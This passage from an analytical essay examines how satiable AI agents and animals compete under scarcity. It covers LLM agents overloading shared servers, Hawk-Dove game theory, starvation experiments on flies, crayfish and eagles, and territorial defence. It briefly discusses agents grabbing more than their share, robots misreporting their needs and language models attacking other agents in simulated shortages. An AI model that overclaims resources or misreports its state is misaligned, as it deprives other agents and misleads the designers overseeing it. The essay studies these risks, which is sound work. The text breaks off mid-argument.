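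The scoring probably contributed. An agent gained a point if it made a request in a round without overload or held back in a round with one, and otherwise lost a point. If two agents used both units, a third lost a point whether it held back or joined in and caused an overload. Against three agents that each make a request half the time at random, making a request gains a point half the time and holding back only one time in eight. If all four agents chose at random, with odds such that none could score better by changing its own, each would make a request about 65% of the time and the system would overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to this, so only the larger models overloaded the system clearly more often than expected from the scoring.

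Even that result is shaky, because the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, including personalities and how the researchers added randomness, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Mori and Johnson also sorted the 154 agents from all the runs into three groups by their behaviour.

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Requests that succeeded | Longest wait for a unit, on average |
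|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 13.1% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 73.5 rounds |

The paper calls these groups tribes, after *Lord of the Flies*, but the agents had no way to form alliances. The groups partly reflect the prompts. Nearly three quarters of the optimistic and trend-following agents turned out opportunistic, and 58% of the cautious ones turned out conservative. Caution kept overload low, but three conservative agents got nothing in 100 rounds. If they had needed the resource to keep working, they would have failed without setting off any overload alarm.

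The group figures also fit poorly with the larger models' overload rate of 72.5%, which implies that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models were in the aggressive group, whose average is 21%. Even if those 19 accounted for all of the group's overloads, the average could not reach 54%. Either the two figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

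### Seven very small models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, March 2026) describes a related experiment with seven agents and capacities from one to six. The models were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3, from 2020.

Each of these models received the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicted the next digit, without reasoning about the problem or being given the capacity. A separate program used the capacity to convert the prediction into a probability that there would be room. The agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1, determined how far it followed the prediction or did the opposite, and a weighted coin flip then decided whether it made a request.

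"Increasing intelligence" here means adding features to the population. Johnson compared five levels:

1. Agents choose at random, with a probability of capacity divided by number of agents.
2. Agents have identical models, and their dispositions adapt to their results.
3. Agents have different models and fixed dispositions.
4. Agents have different models and adapting dispositions.
5. Agents also form groups with others of similar disposition.

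When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, random choice caused the fewest overloads, and identical adapting agents caused the most because all seven could move together. With more capacity, the order changed, and levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

Group sizes explain much of this pattern. The agents at level 5 usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. If one group makes requests while the other holds back, there are three or four requests, which exceeds a capacity of two but not four. Grouping also limits how many agents move together. At a capacity of two, it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. However, Johnson programmed the grouping mechanism and leaves open whether agents would develop one like it on their own.

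At a capacity of one, the level 5 agents overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for random choice. Johnson reports that some individuals still did very well, with those that followed the predictions winning 84.2% of the time. But holding back during an overload also counted as a win, and an agent could have received a unit in at most 8.5% of rounds. The followers won mostly by correctly predicting that there would be no room, so a satiable agent that needed the unit would have gone without it in most of the rounds it won.

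Johnson responds to worries about model size by saying that small devices will run small models, and cites the study with Mori as evidence that larger models have the same problem. That evidence has the weaknesses described above. Johnson advises using identical, cheap software when seven electric cars share two charging stations, but says that seven cars sharing five stations would benefit from diverse models that learn. The identical software works only if its designer knows the capacity and the number of cars, because random choice at level 1 depends on their ratio.

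### A race for computing power

In both of these experiments, an agent could only ask for one unit or none. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when agents choose how much to request. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with 20 TFLOPS of computing power (a TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second). Each could request between 2 and 8. If the total exceeded 20, the server reduced every request by the same factor:

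amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

Because of the square, excess requests shrink the total the server delivers. If all five agents request 4, each gets 4. If one of them requests 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2. An agent that wants as much as possible for itself should still request 8, whatever the others do.

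Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One put the agent's own results first and avoiding overload second, another reversed the order, and the last stated both goals without ranking them. The first prompt led to the worst overload. The other two led to less, but neither eliminated it over five rounds, even though the agents received a report on allocations and reductions after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to cut back.

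The agents in this test always benefited from more computing power, so they weren't satiable. Satiable agents could still cause the same kind of overload. Suppose each has a set point of 5 TFLOPS. If all five request exactly that, the total is 25 and each gets 3.2. An agent that responds to its deficit by asking for more makes the reduction steeper for everyone, and if all five request 8, each gets only 2. Agents could avoid this if enough of them lowered their requests after an overload.

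### Too little, or badly shared?

Each of these experiments combines a real shortage with a failure to coordinate. If four agents want one unit each and there are only two units, they can't all have one, however well they coordinate. But if fewer than two units are delivered, coordination has failed.

| Case | Wanted | Available | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coin-flipping agents | 4 units | 2 units | 1 unit on average |
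| Four agents with 72.5% overload | 4 units | 2 units | At most 0.55 units on average |
| Five agents that each request 8 TFLOPS | 40 TFLOPS | 20 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS |

Agents that flip a coin to decide whether to make a request waste half of the supply, so they are a weak baseline. They could reduce overload to about 5% by making requests only a quarter of the time, but they would then receive a combined 0.84 units a round. When three agents split 14 units equally and all fail, the shortage causes one failure and the equal split causes the other two. Similarly, 50 grams of food a day could never have fed all of Nicholson's larvae, but it could have raised more than the few that matured.

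The four agents could avoid both overload and waste by taking turns, with two making requests in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds. But they would have to agree on the order, which is hard if they can't communicate. A simple alternative is for each agent to repeat its last choice if exactly two agents made requests in the previous round, and otherwise to flip a coin. This soon ends the overloads, but it turns scramble competition into contest competition, because the same two agents then get a unit in every round and the others never do.

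Turn-taking also helps only agents whose reserves last until their next turn. It can't resolve a severe shortage, so somebody would still have to decide which agents go without (triage).

Showing agents the total capacity isn't enough to prevent overload. Mori and Johnson's agents knew the capacity, and the agents in the computing test got a report after every round, yet overload continued in both. An agent that knows there is room for two of the four still doesn't know whether it should be one of them. A limit on each agent's request is more useful. If the server refused any request above 4 TFLOPS, the total could never exceed 20 and every agent could have 4, twice what they get when all request 8. The visible caps that nearly eliminated overclaiming in the simulations of common resources were also limits on individual requests. But an equal cap is the wrong rule for a severe shortage, because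 it holds every agent below its survival minimum.

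## Fighting when hungry

A crowded agent can go short because others draw on the same supply or because another agent drives it off. Agents can fight over a resource this way when it comes in pieces that one agent can hold and defend, such as a carcass or a charged battery. Biologists have modelled such fights since the 1970s, and they have starved flies, fish and crayfish to see how hunger affects the way they fight. Animals want food only up to a point, so their fights are useful evidence of how satiable agents might behave when far below their set points.

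### The Hawk-Dove game

Two animals compete for a prize worth V, and each plays one of two strategies, Hawk or Dove. A Hawk attacks until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks. The loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the average payoffs as follows.

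| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove gets | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks have equal chances of winning, so each gains V half the time and loses C half the time. Two Doves also have equal chances, but neither gets hurt.

If C is greater than V, whichever strategy is rare does better. A lone Hawk among Doves collects V from every meeting, while the Doves average V/2. A lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing, which beats the loss that the Hawks average. The population therefore settles at a mix in which both strategies do equally well. If p is the share of Hawks, this means

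p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

and so p = V/C. The mix is an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone follows it. It works equally well if some animals are always Hawks or if every animal plays Hawk with probability p. If V is greater than C, all of them fight every time.

Hunger affects V, the value of the prize. In the running example, suppose the prize is a 3-unit meal and V is the fall in drive it brings. For an agent with a deficit of d (at least 3), V is d² − (d − 3)², or 6d − 9. Suppose also that an injury subtracts 30 points.

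| Deficit | Value of the meal | Hawk share | Meetings that end in a fight | Average gain | Average gain if all were Doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 9% | 3.15 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.7 | 49% | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 51 | 1 | 100% | 10.5 | 25.5 |

The meal is worth more than twice as much at a deficit of 5 as at a deficit of 3, but the agents gain no more from it because the extra injuries cancel out the added value. Every agent fights when the deficit is above 6.5.

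This simple version treats all agents as equally hungry. It also fixes the harm from an injury at 30 however hungry the loser is, which makes a large difference. Suppose instead that losing a fight drains 3 units of energy. The harm from losing then also grows with hunger, since the loss raises the drive by 6d + 9. The Hawk share becomes 0.33 at a deficit of 3, 0.54 at 5 and 0.65 at 7. Hunger still makes fighting more common, but some Doves always remain.

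Fighting becomes more attractive when peaceful ways of settling a dispute are slow or expensive. In a teaching example from the College of the Holy Cross, the prize is worth 50, an injury subtracts 100, and when two Doves meet, each loses 10 for the time they spend on threats. That last loss raises the share of Hawks in the population from half to about 58%.

### Fighting to stay alive

Animals in a real flock are rarely all equally hungry. In 1988 the biologists Houston and McNamara published a version of the game in which each animal has its own energy reserves, which rise when it eats and fall as it uses energy. A strategy in their model specifies an action for every level of reserves at every time of day. The model covers a period without breeding, and each animal tries to minimise its chance of dying before the period ends.

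Houston and McNamara thus did not need to assume a value for food. A meal is worth however much it lowers the animal's chance of death, which follows from the animal's reserves. In an example with invented numbers, an agent meets an equally matched rival over a 3-unit meal. If it retreats, it gets nothing. If it fights, it wins half the time, loses but survives 45% of the time, and dies 5% of the time. Its later chance of starving is 40% with reserves of 2 units, 10% with 5, 2% with 8 and 1% with 11. In harsh conditions, these chances of starving double.

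| Reserves | Chance of dying if it retreats | Chance of dying if it fights | Retreats, harsh conditions | Fights, harsh conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 40% | 28% | 80% | 51% |
| 5 units | 10% | 10.5% | 20% | 16% |
| 8 units | 2% | 6.4% | 4% | 7.8% |

In normal conditions only the agent with 2 units should fight, but in harsh conditions the agent with 5 units should fight too. The example assumes that the opponent always fights back, whereas Houston and McNamara worked out what happens when every animal chooses its best rule in response to the others.

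Their stable strategy has the same form. An animal plays Hawk if its reserves are below a threshold and Dove if they are above it. The threshold depends on the time of day. Reserves that are ample at noon may be too small at dusk, before a night without food. When food becomes less reliable or animals use more energy, the strategy changes so that more of them play Hawk.

The threshold rule is also more stable than the mix in the simple game. When the share of Hawks is V/C, both strategies earn the same, so an animal loses nothing by switching. In Houston and McNamara's model, any single animal that departs from the rule lowers its chance of survival.

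Under this rule, a well-fed animal gives way to a hungry one, so the food goes to the animal that needs it more and neither gets hurt. Two animals fight only if both are below the threshold. Differences in hunger therefore help prevent fights, and a shortage that leaves every animal hungry removes those differences. An agent that has had 10 units today and one that has had 4 are less likely to fight over the next meal than two that have had 4 each.

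How much an individual gains by fighting also depends on how aggressive the others are. *The Hawk-Dove game as an average-cost problem* (McNamara, 1991) models animals that compete for one food item after another, with costs that depend on the average aggressiveness of the rest. It first finds the best policy for one animal when that average is constant, then considers the whole population, where each animal's choice contributes to the average.

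### Strength and need

Contestants also differ in strength. Biologists call an animal's ability to win and keep a resource its resource holding potential. Stockermans and Hardy (2013), in *Subjective and objective components of resource value additively increase aggression*, distinguish this from the value of the resource, which has an objective part that depends on the resource itself, such as the size of a piece of food, and a subjective part that depends on the contestant. The same piece of food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. *Colony-level aggression escalates with the value of food resources* (2023) reports that the objective part also matters in fights between groups.

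An agent that expects its opponent to fight gains from fighting if its chance of winning is above C/(V + C). When an injury costs 30, the 3-unit meal is worth fighting for at a 77% chance of winning if the deficit is 3, at 59% if it is 5, and at 37% if it is 10. A hungry enough agent should therefore take on opponents that will probably beat it. (In the extreme case, which biologists call the desperado effect, an animal fights because it has nothing to lose.)

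Maynard Smith and Parker find that if both contestants know which of them is stronger or needier, they can usually settle the contest at once, with the weaker or less needy one retreating. The reverse convention, in which the stronger or needier one retreats, can also be stable, because an animal that defied it would get into fights. But a population that began by ignoring differences in need would not evolve this reverse convention. Escalated fights are more likely when the contestants have poor information, for example when each thinks it is the larger one.

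Bald eagles mostly fit this pattern. *Fighting Behavior in Bald Eagles* (Hansen, 1986) describes eagles that stole salmon carcasses from one another in Alaska. The larger bird won 85% of the 40 contests in which Hansen could compare sizes. Winners had eaten 39% of their fill on average, and losers 68%. Talons struck a body in only 10 of 541 contests, and Hansen saw no injuries.

The eagles were more aggressive when carcasses were scarce. A feeding bird retaliated against 41% of attempts to displace it, compared with 28% when carcasses were plentiful. One eagle struck another with its talons in 7 of 155 contests in the scarce period and 2 of 312 in the plentiful ones. Hansen observed the birds without controlling their food, so something else may have changed between the periods and caused the difference. Individual hunger had no clear effect on whether an eagle looked for its own food or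 stole. Stealing made up 65% of hungry birds' attempts to get food and 50% of attempts by birds that were more than half full, a difference that chance could explain.

### Experiments with hungry animals

Stockermans and Hardy did control what their animals needed, though they varied age instead of hunger. They studied a wasp whose females fight over caterpillars to lay their eggs on. An old female has less time left to find another caterpillar, so the one she has should matter more to her. In 79 contests between closely matched females, pairs of old wasps were more aggressive than pairs of young ones, and pairs with large caterpillars were more aggressive than pairs with small ones. The wasps' age accounted for 43% of the variation in aggression, and caterpillar size for 9%.

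*‘Hangry’ Drosophila*, by Edmunds, Wigby and Perry (2021), found that male fruit flies that had gone without food for two or more days were more aggressive than fed ones, although they had lost weight. The study compared 265 pairs of males beside a small patch of food. Some pairs had eaten normally, and others had gone without food for one to six days. Hungry males spent more time on the patch, where they kept running into each other, so crowding may explain part of the increase in aggression.

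In *Fighting Strategies in Crayfish Orconectes rusticus (Decapoda, Cambaridae) Differ with Hunger State*, Stocker and Huber (2001) matched 40 pairs of crayfish by weight and left half of them unfed for about two weeks. Hungry pairs escalated faster, which leaves less time to judge an opponent before the fighting becomes dangerous, but their fights did not last longer or reach a higher peak intensity. The unfed animals had lost only about half a percent of their weight, so the experiment mostly tested hunger without weakness.

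Longer or harsher hunger can weaken an animal so much that it loses fights it would once have won. In *Differences in energy source storage in eye stalks between two species*, Miki, Fukuda and colleagues (2022) paired stalk-eyed flies of the same sex, matched by eye span, and let each pair compete. They then starved the winners, kept feeding the losers, and had the same pairs compete again.

| Time without food | Wins by male former winners | Wins by female former winners |
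|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| 24 hours | 60% | 58% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 42% |
| 72 hours | Most had died | 20% |

When the researchers fed the surviving females again, their winning rate recovered within a day. In the example where an injury counts as a loss of 30, a 26% chance of winning is too low to justify a fight, even at a deficit of 10. Severe hunger can therefore make a meal more valuable but leave the animal with less reason to fight for it.

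Hunger can also raise aggression at first and then lower it. In *Aggressive Behaviour of Drosophila suzukii in Relation to Environmental and Social Factors*, males of another fruit fly species took an average of 141 seconds to start fighting if they had just eaten, 67 seconds after two hours without food, and 437 seconds after twelve. By contrast, starving blind cavefish become more aggressive and defend small feeding territories, according to *Divergent Evolution of Male Aggressive Behaviour* (Bierbach, Klein and colleagues, 2011).

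Results differ even within one species. *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* found that common fruit flies threatened and fenced with each other less after a day without food, while Edmunds and colleagues found more aggression after two days or longer. Timing also matters, since the same team found in *A resource-poor developmental diet reduces adult aggression in male Drosophila melanogaster* that males raised on a poor diet became less aggressive adults.

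The experiments support the idea that need makes a resource worth fighting for, but they don't show that a hungrier animal always fights more. Hunger raises the value of winning but can lower the chance of it, and which effect is stronger depends on the species and on how long the hunger lasts. The two effects are hard to separate because researchers can rarely measure fighting ability directly. According to *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* (Haluts, Jordan and Gov, 2023), experiments seldom give more than anecdotal support for one class of contest model over another.

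### Overestimating the prize

An animal could also fight too much because it misjudges what the food is worth. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* (Dugatkin and Dugatkin, 2011) simulated animals that competed with their neighbours on a grid for food items worth 0 to 100 units, 50 on average. An animal fought for an item if it judged the item to be worth more than 50. Some animals judged accurately. Others overestimated or underestimated the food, either always, only when hungry, or only when relatively full, making seven strategies in all. The animals that gathered the most food left the most descendants.

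A single strategy took over in each of 360 runs. "Always overestimate" won 269 times and "overestimate when hungry" won the other 91. In later runs, the successful strategies started at 1% of a population that otherwise judged accurately. They took over in 30% to 100% of these runs, depending on the settings, and died out in the rest.

The rules of the simulation explain much of this. If neither animal was willing to fight, they split the item equally. If only one was willing, it took 75% and the other got nothing. Suppose an item is worth 40 units. Two accurate animals don't fight and get 20 each. An animal that overestimates the item's value by half thinks it is worth 60 and is ready to fight, so it gets 30 units from an accurate opponent without fighting. This advantage makes exaggeration spread. Once every animal overestimates, they fight over the same item. The winner gets 30 units,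 10 are wasted, and the loser may also lose some of the food it had already eaten, so the population ends up with less food.

These animals were not satiable, because they could eat without limit and the last unit was worth as much as the first. In a satiable population, winning another item would do little for an animal near its set point, so overestimating only when hungry might do better than it did here, though nobody has shown this with the simulation. The result still suggests that a developer who selects agents by how much of a resource they secure could favour those that exaggerate their needs.

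### Gambling on survival

Hunger also changes how animals should treat other risks. According to the energy-budget rule, an animal that can meet its needs from a steady food source should choose it over a variable one with the same average. If the steady source always gives too little to survive on, the animal should choose the variable one. Stocker and Huber likewise note that, in theory, animals should take more risks when foraging after a long time without food.

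An agent with a squared drive breaks this rule. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 units and an even chance of 0 or 8, it takes the 4 units, because they leave it with a drive of 36 and the gamble leaves it with an average of 52. It then fails for certain. The squared drive makes the agent dislike variation at every level of supply, including levels at which only a gamble can save it.

A fight can be this kind of gamble. Two agents with 8 units between them are in a severe shortage. If they share equally, each has 4 and both fail. If they fight for the whole supply, the winner survives on 8 and the loser has nothing. An agent that minimises its drive would start this fight only if its chance of winning were above two thirds. An agent that minimises its chance of failing, like the animals in Houston and McNamara's model, would fight at any odds. So hunger makes an agent with a squared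 drive more willing to fight when it can win a meal for a fixed penalty, but not always when it must stake the food it already has.

A designer could correct the drive by adding a penalty for ending the day below 5 units. With a penalty of F points, the sure 4 units score 36 + F and the gamble scores 52 + F/2, so the agent gambles if F is above 32. But the penalty also makes some meals far more valuable. If F is 50, a 3-unit meal is worth 77 points instead of 27 to an agent that has 4 units, because the meal lifts it above the survival minimum. The same meal is still worth only 45 to an agent that has 1 unit, because it would remain below the minimum. The penalty therefore creates the strongest motive to fight in agents that are one meal short of the minimum.

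The designer has to choose between an agent that may accept a failure it could have avoided and one that may take desperate risks, some of which endanger others. The first seems better if the agent can restart when supplies recover, but the choice is less clear if it runs a ventilator or a water pump.

### From animals to built agents

Injury is the part of the model most likely to differ for AI agents. A program that tries to take another's place on a server can't be injured, and if it loses only 5 points in a failed attempt, agents in the simple game will always fight, even at a deficit of 3. Robots can damage each other, and a designer can penalise attacks by software, but the penalty has to increase with the agents' hunger. A penalty of 30 points holds the Hawk share to 0.3 at a deficit of 3, but a deficit of 10 requires 170 points. Taking the penalty in units of the resource can backfire,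 because losing 3 units raises the attacker's deficit from 3 to 6, which makes its next 3-unit meal worth 27 points instead of 9.

Agents that can't hurt each other can still waste resources on a dispute. Maynard Smith and Parker describe a "war of attrition", in which two contestants keep up their threats until one gives in, and both waste resources while they wait. In the stable strategy, the amount each is willing to waste varies at random around an average equal to the value of the prize. Together, they then waste as much, on average, as the prize is worth, so neither can expect a net gain. Two programs that keep retrying a request and blocking each other could end up in the same position, and the hungrier they were, the longer they would continue.

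Unlike an animal, a built agent may have a backup that can restore it after death. A backup makes losing a fight less serious, which encourages fighting, but it also makes running out of supplies less serious, which removes the reason for the most desperate fights. These effects occur only if the agent's objective takes the backup into account. The squared drive doesn't, since it is 100 at zero units with or without a backup.

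Designers may be able to read an agent's needs directly, which a rival eagle can't do. If a charging dock can measure each robot's battery, it can serve the emptiest one first, and the robots have nothing to fight about. It shouldn't rely on what the robots report, since a robot with a deficit of 3 gains by reporting 10. Eagles seem to have a safeguard against such bluffs. Hungry birds displayed about four times as often as birds that were more than half full, and 85% of new arrivals that displayed then attempted a theft, compared with 38% of those that didn't. Hansen suggests that the signal is reliable because the display draws attention to the throat, where a full crop (a pouch for storing food) would reveal that the bird wasn't hungry.

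Reading an internal state is harder if the agent learned its needs in training, but it can be possible. The Donders Institute's *Linking neuroscience to social-science using AI-agents* describes simulated foragers that evolved under pressure to survive. They spread out when their energy was high and crowded together when it was low, apparently because the others' positions helped them find food. Some of their artificial neurons tracked energy. When researchers fixed these neurons at a low level, the foragers sensed hunger they didn't have and crowded together sooner. The experiment was about crowding, not fighting, but it shows that a hunger signal can arise without a designer adding it, and that researchers can find and change it.

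Training also differs from natural selection. An evolutionarily stable strategy matters for animals because more successful variants leave more offspring. A developer can train every agent to play Dove, and no Hawk will appear just because it would do well. But a Hawk could come from another developer, or an agent that keeps learning from its own rewards could discover that attacking a Dove yields twice as much as playing Dove too, when either might lose. Language models are first trained on human writing, which contains many examples of both strategies, and some have attacked other agents in simulated shortages.

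Developers can also choose strategies other than Hawk and Dove. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a strategy is stable only against a specified list of alternatives, and they discuss a Retaliator, which threatens like a Dove but fights back if attacked. At a deficit of 10 and an injury cost of 30, Retaliators average 25.5 points when they meet each other, while a Hawk that attacks them averages 10.5. Retaliators can therefore avoid fighting at a level of hunger at which Hawks and Doves would end up fighting every time. But if a Retaliator mistakes a harmless move for an attack, it will start a fight, and the other will fight back.

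## Territories and respect for ownership

An agent that wins a meal in a fight may have to fight again for the next one. It can avoid some of these fights by controlling the place the food comes from. *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* (Oldfield, Harris and Hofmann, 2015) defines a territory as the space an animal defends when it guards a resource and stays attached to one site. A robot that keeps others away from a charging dock has a territory in this sense.

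### When defence pays

Few animals defend everything they use. *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (Brown, 1964) uses two conditions to explain why bird species differ in what they defend. The birds must be competing for something scarce, and the benefit of guarding it must outweigh the time, energy and risk involved. Brown called the second condition economic defendability. Brandt's cormorants defend their nests and a few feet around them but not their food, because a bird can't keep others out of the sea where it feeds. A male sage grouse could guard a feeding area, but food isn't scarce in the breeding season, so the effort would be wasted.

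Defence is therefore worthwhile at intermediate levels of supply. Suppose an agent from the running example has a single patch that yields y units a day. If it doesn't defend the patch, rivals take 40% of the yield. Defending it keeps all rivals out but uses 1 unit.

| Yield | Left without defence | Left with defence | Does a satiable agent defend? | Does a maximiser defend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
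| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | No | No |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 12 | 19 | No | Yes |

Below a yield of 2.5, defending the patch uses up more than rivals would take. Above about 16.7, the satiable agent gains nothing by defending, because it reaches its set point of 10 even after the theft. The maximiser keeps defending however rich the patch becomes.

Golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya behaved much like the satiable agent. In 1973, a dry year with few flowers, some held territories around flowering mint plants. In 1975, a wetter year, they mostly left the flowers undefended. Gill and Wolf marked flowers in both years and recorded which birds visited them (*Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, 1979).

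| Males | Nectar lost to other birds | Share of daylight needed for feeding without losses | With losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 8% | 18% | 21% |
| Nonterritorial | 36–46% | 15% | 25% |

The nonterritorial males could still meet their needs in a quarter of the day, although their losses look large. They got 2.7 microlitres of nectar per flower. By Gill and Wolf's estimate, a territory would have had to provide 4.0 to 5.5 microlitres per flower to be worth defending, and the flowers would have provided only 4.4 even without competitors. The lower threshold was also visible, since territorial males got the least nectar, under 2 microlitres per flower, just before they abandoned their territories. But most of the comparison is between different years, so something other than the flowers may have contributed.

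A study of Hawaiian honeycreepers also supports the idea of a threshold. Carpenter and MacMillen (1975), in *Threshold model of feeding territoriality*, compared the energy in a day's nectar with the energy budgets of territorial and nonterritorial birds. The results fitted the paper's cost-benefit model, and the amount of nectar mattered more than the number of intruders or how the flowers were spread out.

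Territories can persist even when food is plentiful. Kilgo, Garabedian and colleagues (2021), in *Food resources affect territoriality of invasive wild pig sounders*, tracked 18 family groups of wild pigs around a South Carolina landfill that received about 900 tonnes of waste a day. Neighbouring groups shared slightly more space near the waste, but on average less than 30% of their home ranges overlapped, and they used the shared parts little. The researchers inferred territoriality from this separation and did not observe the pigs defending anything. Brown suggested that birds might keep territories they don't need for food because aggressive birds that shut others out of breeding produce more of the next generation. Designers of satiable agents have no reason to reproduce that motive, but they could do so by accident if they select agents by how much they hold.

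### How much land is enough?

Now suppose that land consists of many patches and that rivals empty any patch an agent leaves undefended. Each patch yields y units and costs 1 unit to defend, so an agent that needs 10 units must hold

10/(y − 1) patches.

The table applies this to a piece of land with 20 patches. The last column shows how many agents could reach their set points if they shared the land without defending it.

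| Yield per patch | Patches each agent needs | Full territories on the land | Agents the land could satisfy without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 0 | 2 |

A satiable agent limits its territory to what it needs. When each patch yields 6, it holds two patches and leaves the other 18 alone, whereas a maximiser would take any patch that yields more than 1. On poorer land, a satiable agent needs more territory. If the yield falls from 6 to 2, it needs five times as much land to get the same amount of food. Total output falls by two thirds, but the number of territories the land can support falls by four fifths, because guards now consume half of the output.

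Suppose eight agents live on this land when the yield is 3. The total of 60 units is an ordinary shortage. The first four agents to arrive take five patches each and reach their set points, and the other four get nothing and fail. Equal shares would give each agent 7.5 units without defence. Even if every agent defended its share, 2.5 patches each would provide exactly the survival minimum of 5. But an owner's drive keeps falling until it holds five patches, so it has no reason to stop at 2.5.

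Hummingbirds enlarge their territories when food becomes scarcer. The Stanford essay *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes a migrating hummingbird that expanded its territory after researchers covered half the flowers in it with cloth. Using a scale under the bird's perch, the researchers also found that hummingbirds adjusted the size of their territories until they gained as much weight per day as possible. This is closer to maximising than to meeting a fixed daily need, so the experiment supports the patch calculation's prediction that scarcity enlarges territories, but not its exact limit.

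Intruders also affect territory size, and rich land attracts more of them. Eberhard and Ewald (1994), in *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size*, gave Anna's hummingbirds patches of 20 artificial flowers that supplied two to three times an owner's daily needs. Owners defended smaller areas when intruders came more often, while differences in food had no clear effect of their own. Results vary in the other studies they review. In honeyeaters, for example, territory size depended on food and not on intruders.

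The resources needed to defend a patch are therefore unlikely to stay at 1 unit. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, recorded every visit that tagged birds made to a grid of 45 feeders. Birds had less exclusive use of a feeder when there were more competitors or when the nectar was sweeter, although their apparent ability to defend it hadn't changed. If defending a patch takes 2 units instead of 1, an agent needs 2.5 patches at a yield of 6, and no number of patches is enough at a yield of 2.

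### Foragers with a calorie target

In the patch calculation, the agents hold territories from the start. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Freeman, Anderies and colleagues, 2019) models how a population might come to divide its land. Human foragers have divided land to very different degrees. In the Kalahari, visitors to a camp shared its food, while among the Modoc of California, crossing a boundary meant war.

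The foragers in the model are satiable. Each stops foraging once it meets its calorie target, or after 12 hours a day if it doesn't. The model has two groups of foragers and two habitats, one richest in summer and the other in winter. Food in each habitat regrows but runs down when foragers take too much. Foragers shift their time towards the habitat that gives more food for the same effort, but more slowly if they know little about the other habitat.

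When the population is small, everyone meets the target whether the groups mix or keep to separate habitats. As it grows, moving between habitats works better if the seasons are strong, because one habitat is rich while the other is poor. If the seasons are weak, it is better to stay put.

Moving between habitats is risky when the population is close to the most the land can support. In the version with the strongest seasons, foragers who divide their time evenly still meet their target, though they work about 8 hours a day instead of 5. But if a drought or a ceremony first brings everyone into one habitat, they deplete it, move on together and deplete the other. The habitats never fully recover, and the foragers fall 10–20% short of their target every other year.

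Ownership can prevent these swings. Freeman and colleagues added a penalty for entering the other group's habitat, such as the risk of attack or having to give a ritual gift. When seasonal differences were somewhat weaker, the groups always ended up in separate habitats and could meet their targets from a wider range of starting positions. When seasonal differences were strongest, this division would fail because each group would overuse its own habitat in the lean months.

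If the population is only 6 or 7% larger than the one near the limit, no arrangement of land use can meet everyone's needs. Everyone works the full 12 hours and still falls short for part of the year, a condition that Freeman and colleagues call "Malthusian Purgatory". Because foragers are already working as long as they can, they can't adjust their effort to the food around them. This weakens the feedback that used to mix the groups, so land use can stay divided just because it started that way. Dividing the land doesn't relieve the shortage. Only migration or a smaller population would.

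A boundary can keep satiable agents from exhausting a barely sufficient supply, but it can't make up for a supply that is too small. Freeman and colleagues set the entry cost themselves, so their model doesn't explain why hungry foragers would respect a boundary.

### Owners fight, intruders retreat

Animals may respect ownership because they follow a rule that Maynard Smith and Parker named Bourgeois: an animal plays Hawk if it is the owner and Dove if it is the intruder. When two animals that follow this rule meet, the intruder leaves and neither gets hurt. The rule can work even if owners are no stronger or hungrier than intruders, because it needs only a difference that both can recognise.

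With the earlier values for a deficit of 5 (21 points for the meal, 30 for an injury), agents in the mix of Hawks and Doves gain an average of 3.15 points per meeting. Under the Bourgeois rule, an agent that is the owner half the time gains an average of 10.5, as much as if everyone were a Dove. An intruder that breaks the rule and attacks an owner that fights back loses an average of 4.5 points, while one that retreats loses nothing.

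The rule holds only if the meal is worth less than the harm from an injury, so it can fail when intruders are hungry enough. At a deficit of 10, the meal is worth 51 points, and intruders do better by attacking.

The opposite rule, in which owners retreat and intruders take over, is stable in the simple game whenever the Bourgeois rule is, but it seems to be very rare in nature. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two reported cases, a social spider and a captive fish.

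### Grafen's objection

Both the prize and the injury have fixed values in this game. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that for a territory they depend on whether the population respects ownership. The argument runs as follows:

1. If others respect ownership, an intruder that wins a territory can expect to keep it for a long time. Respect therefore raises the value of winning.
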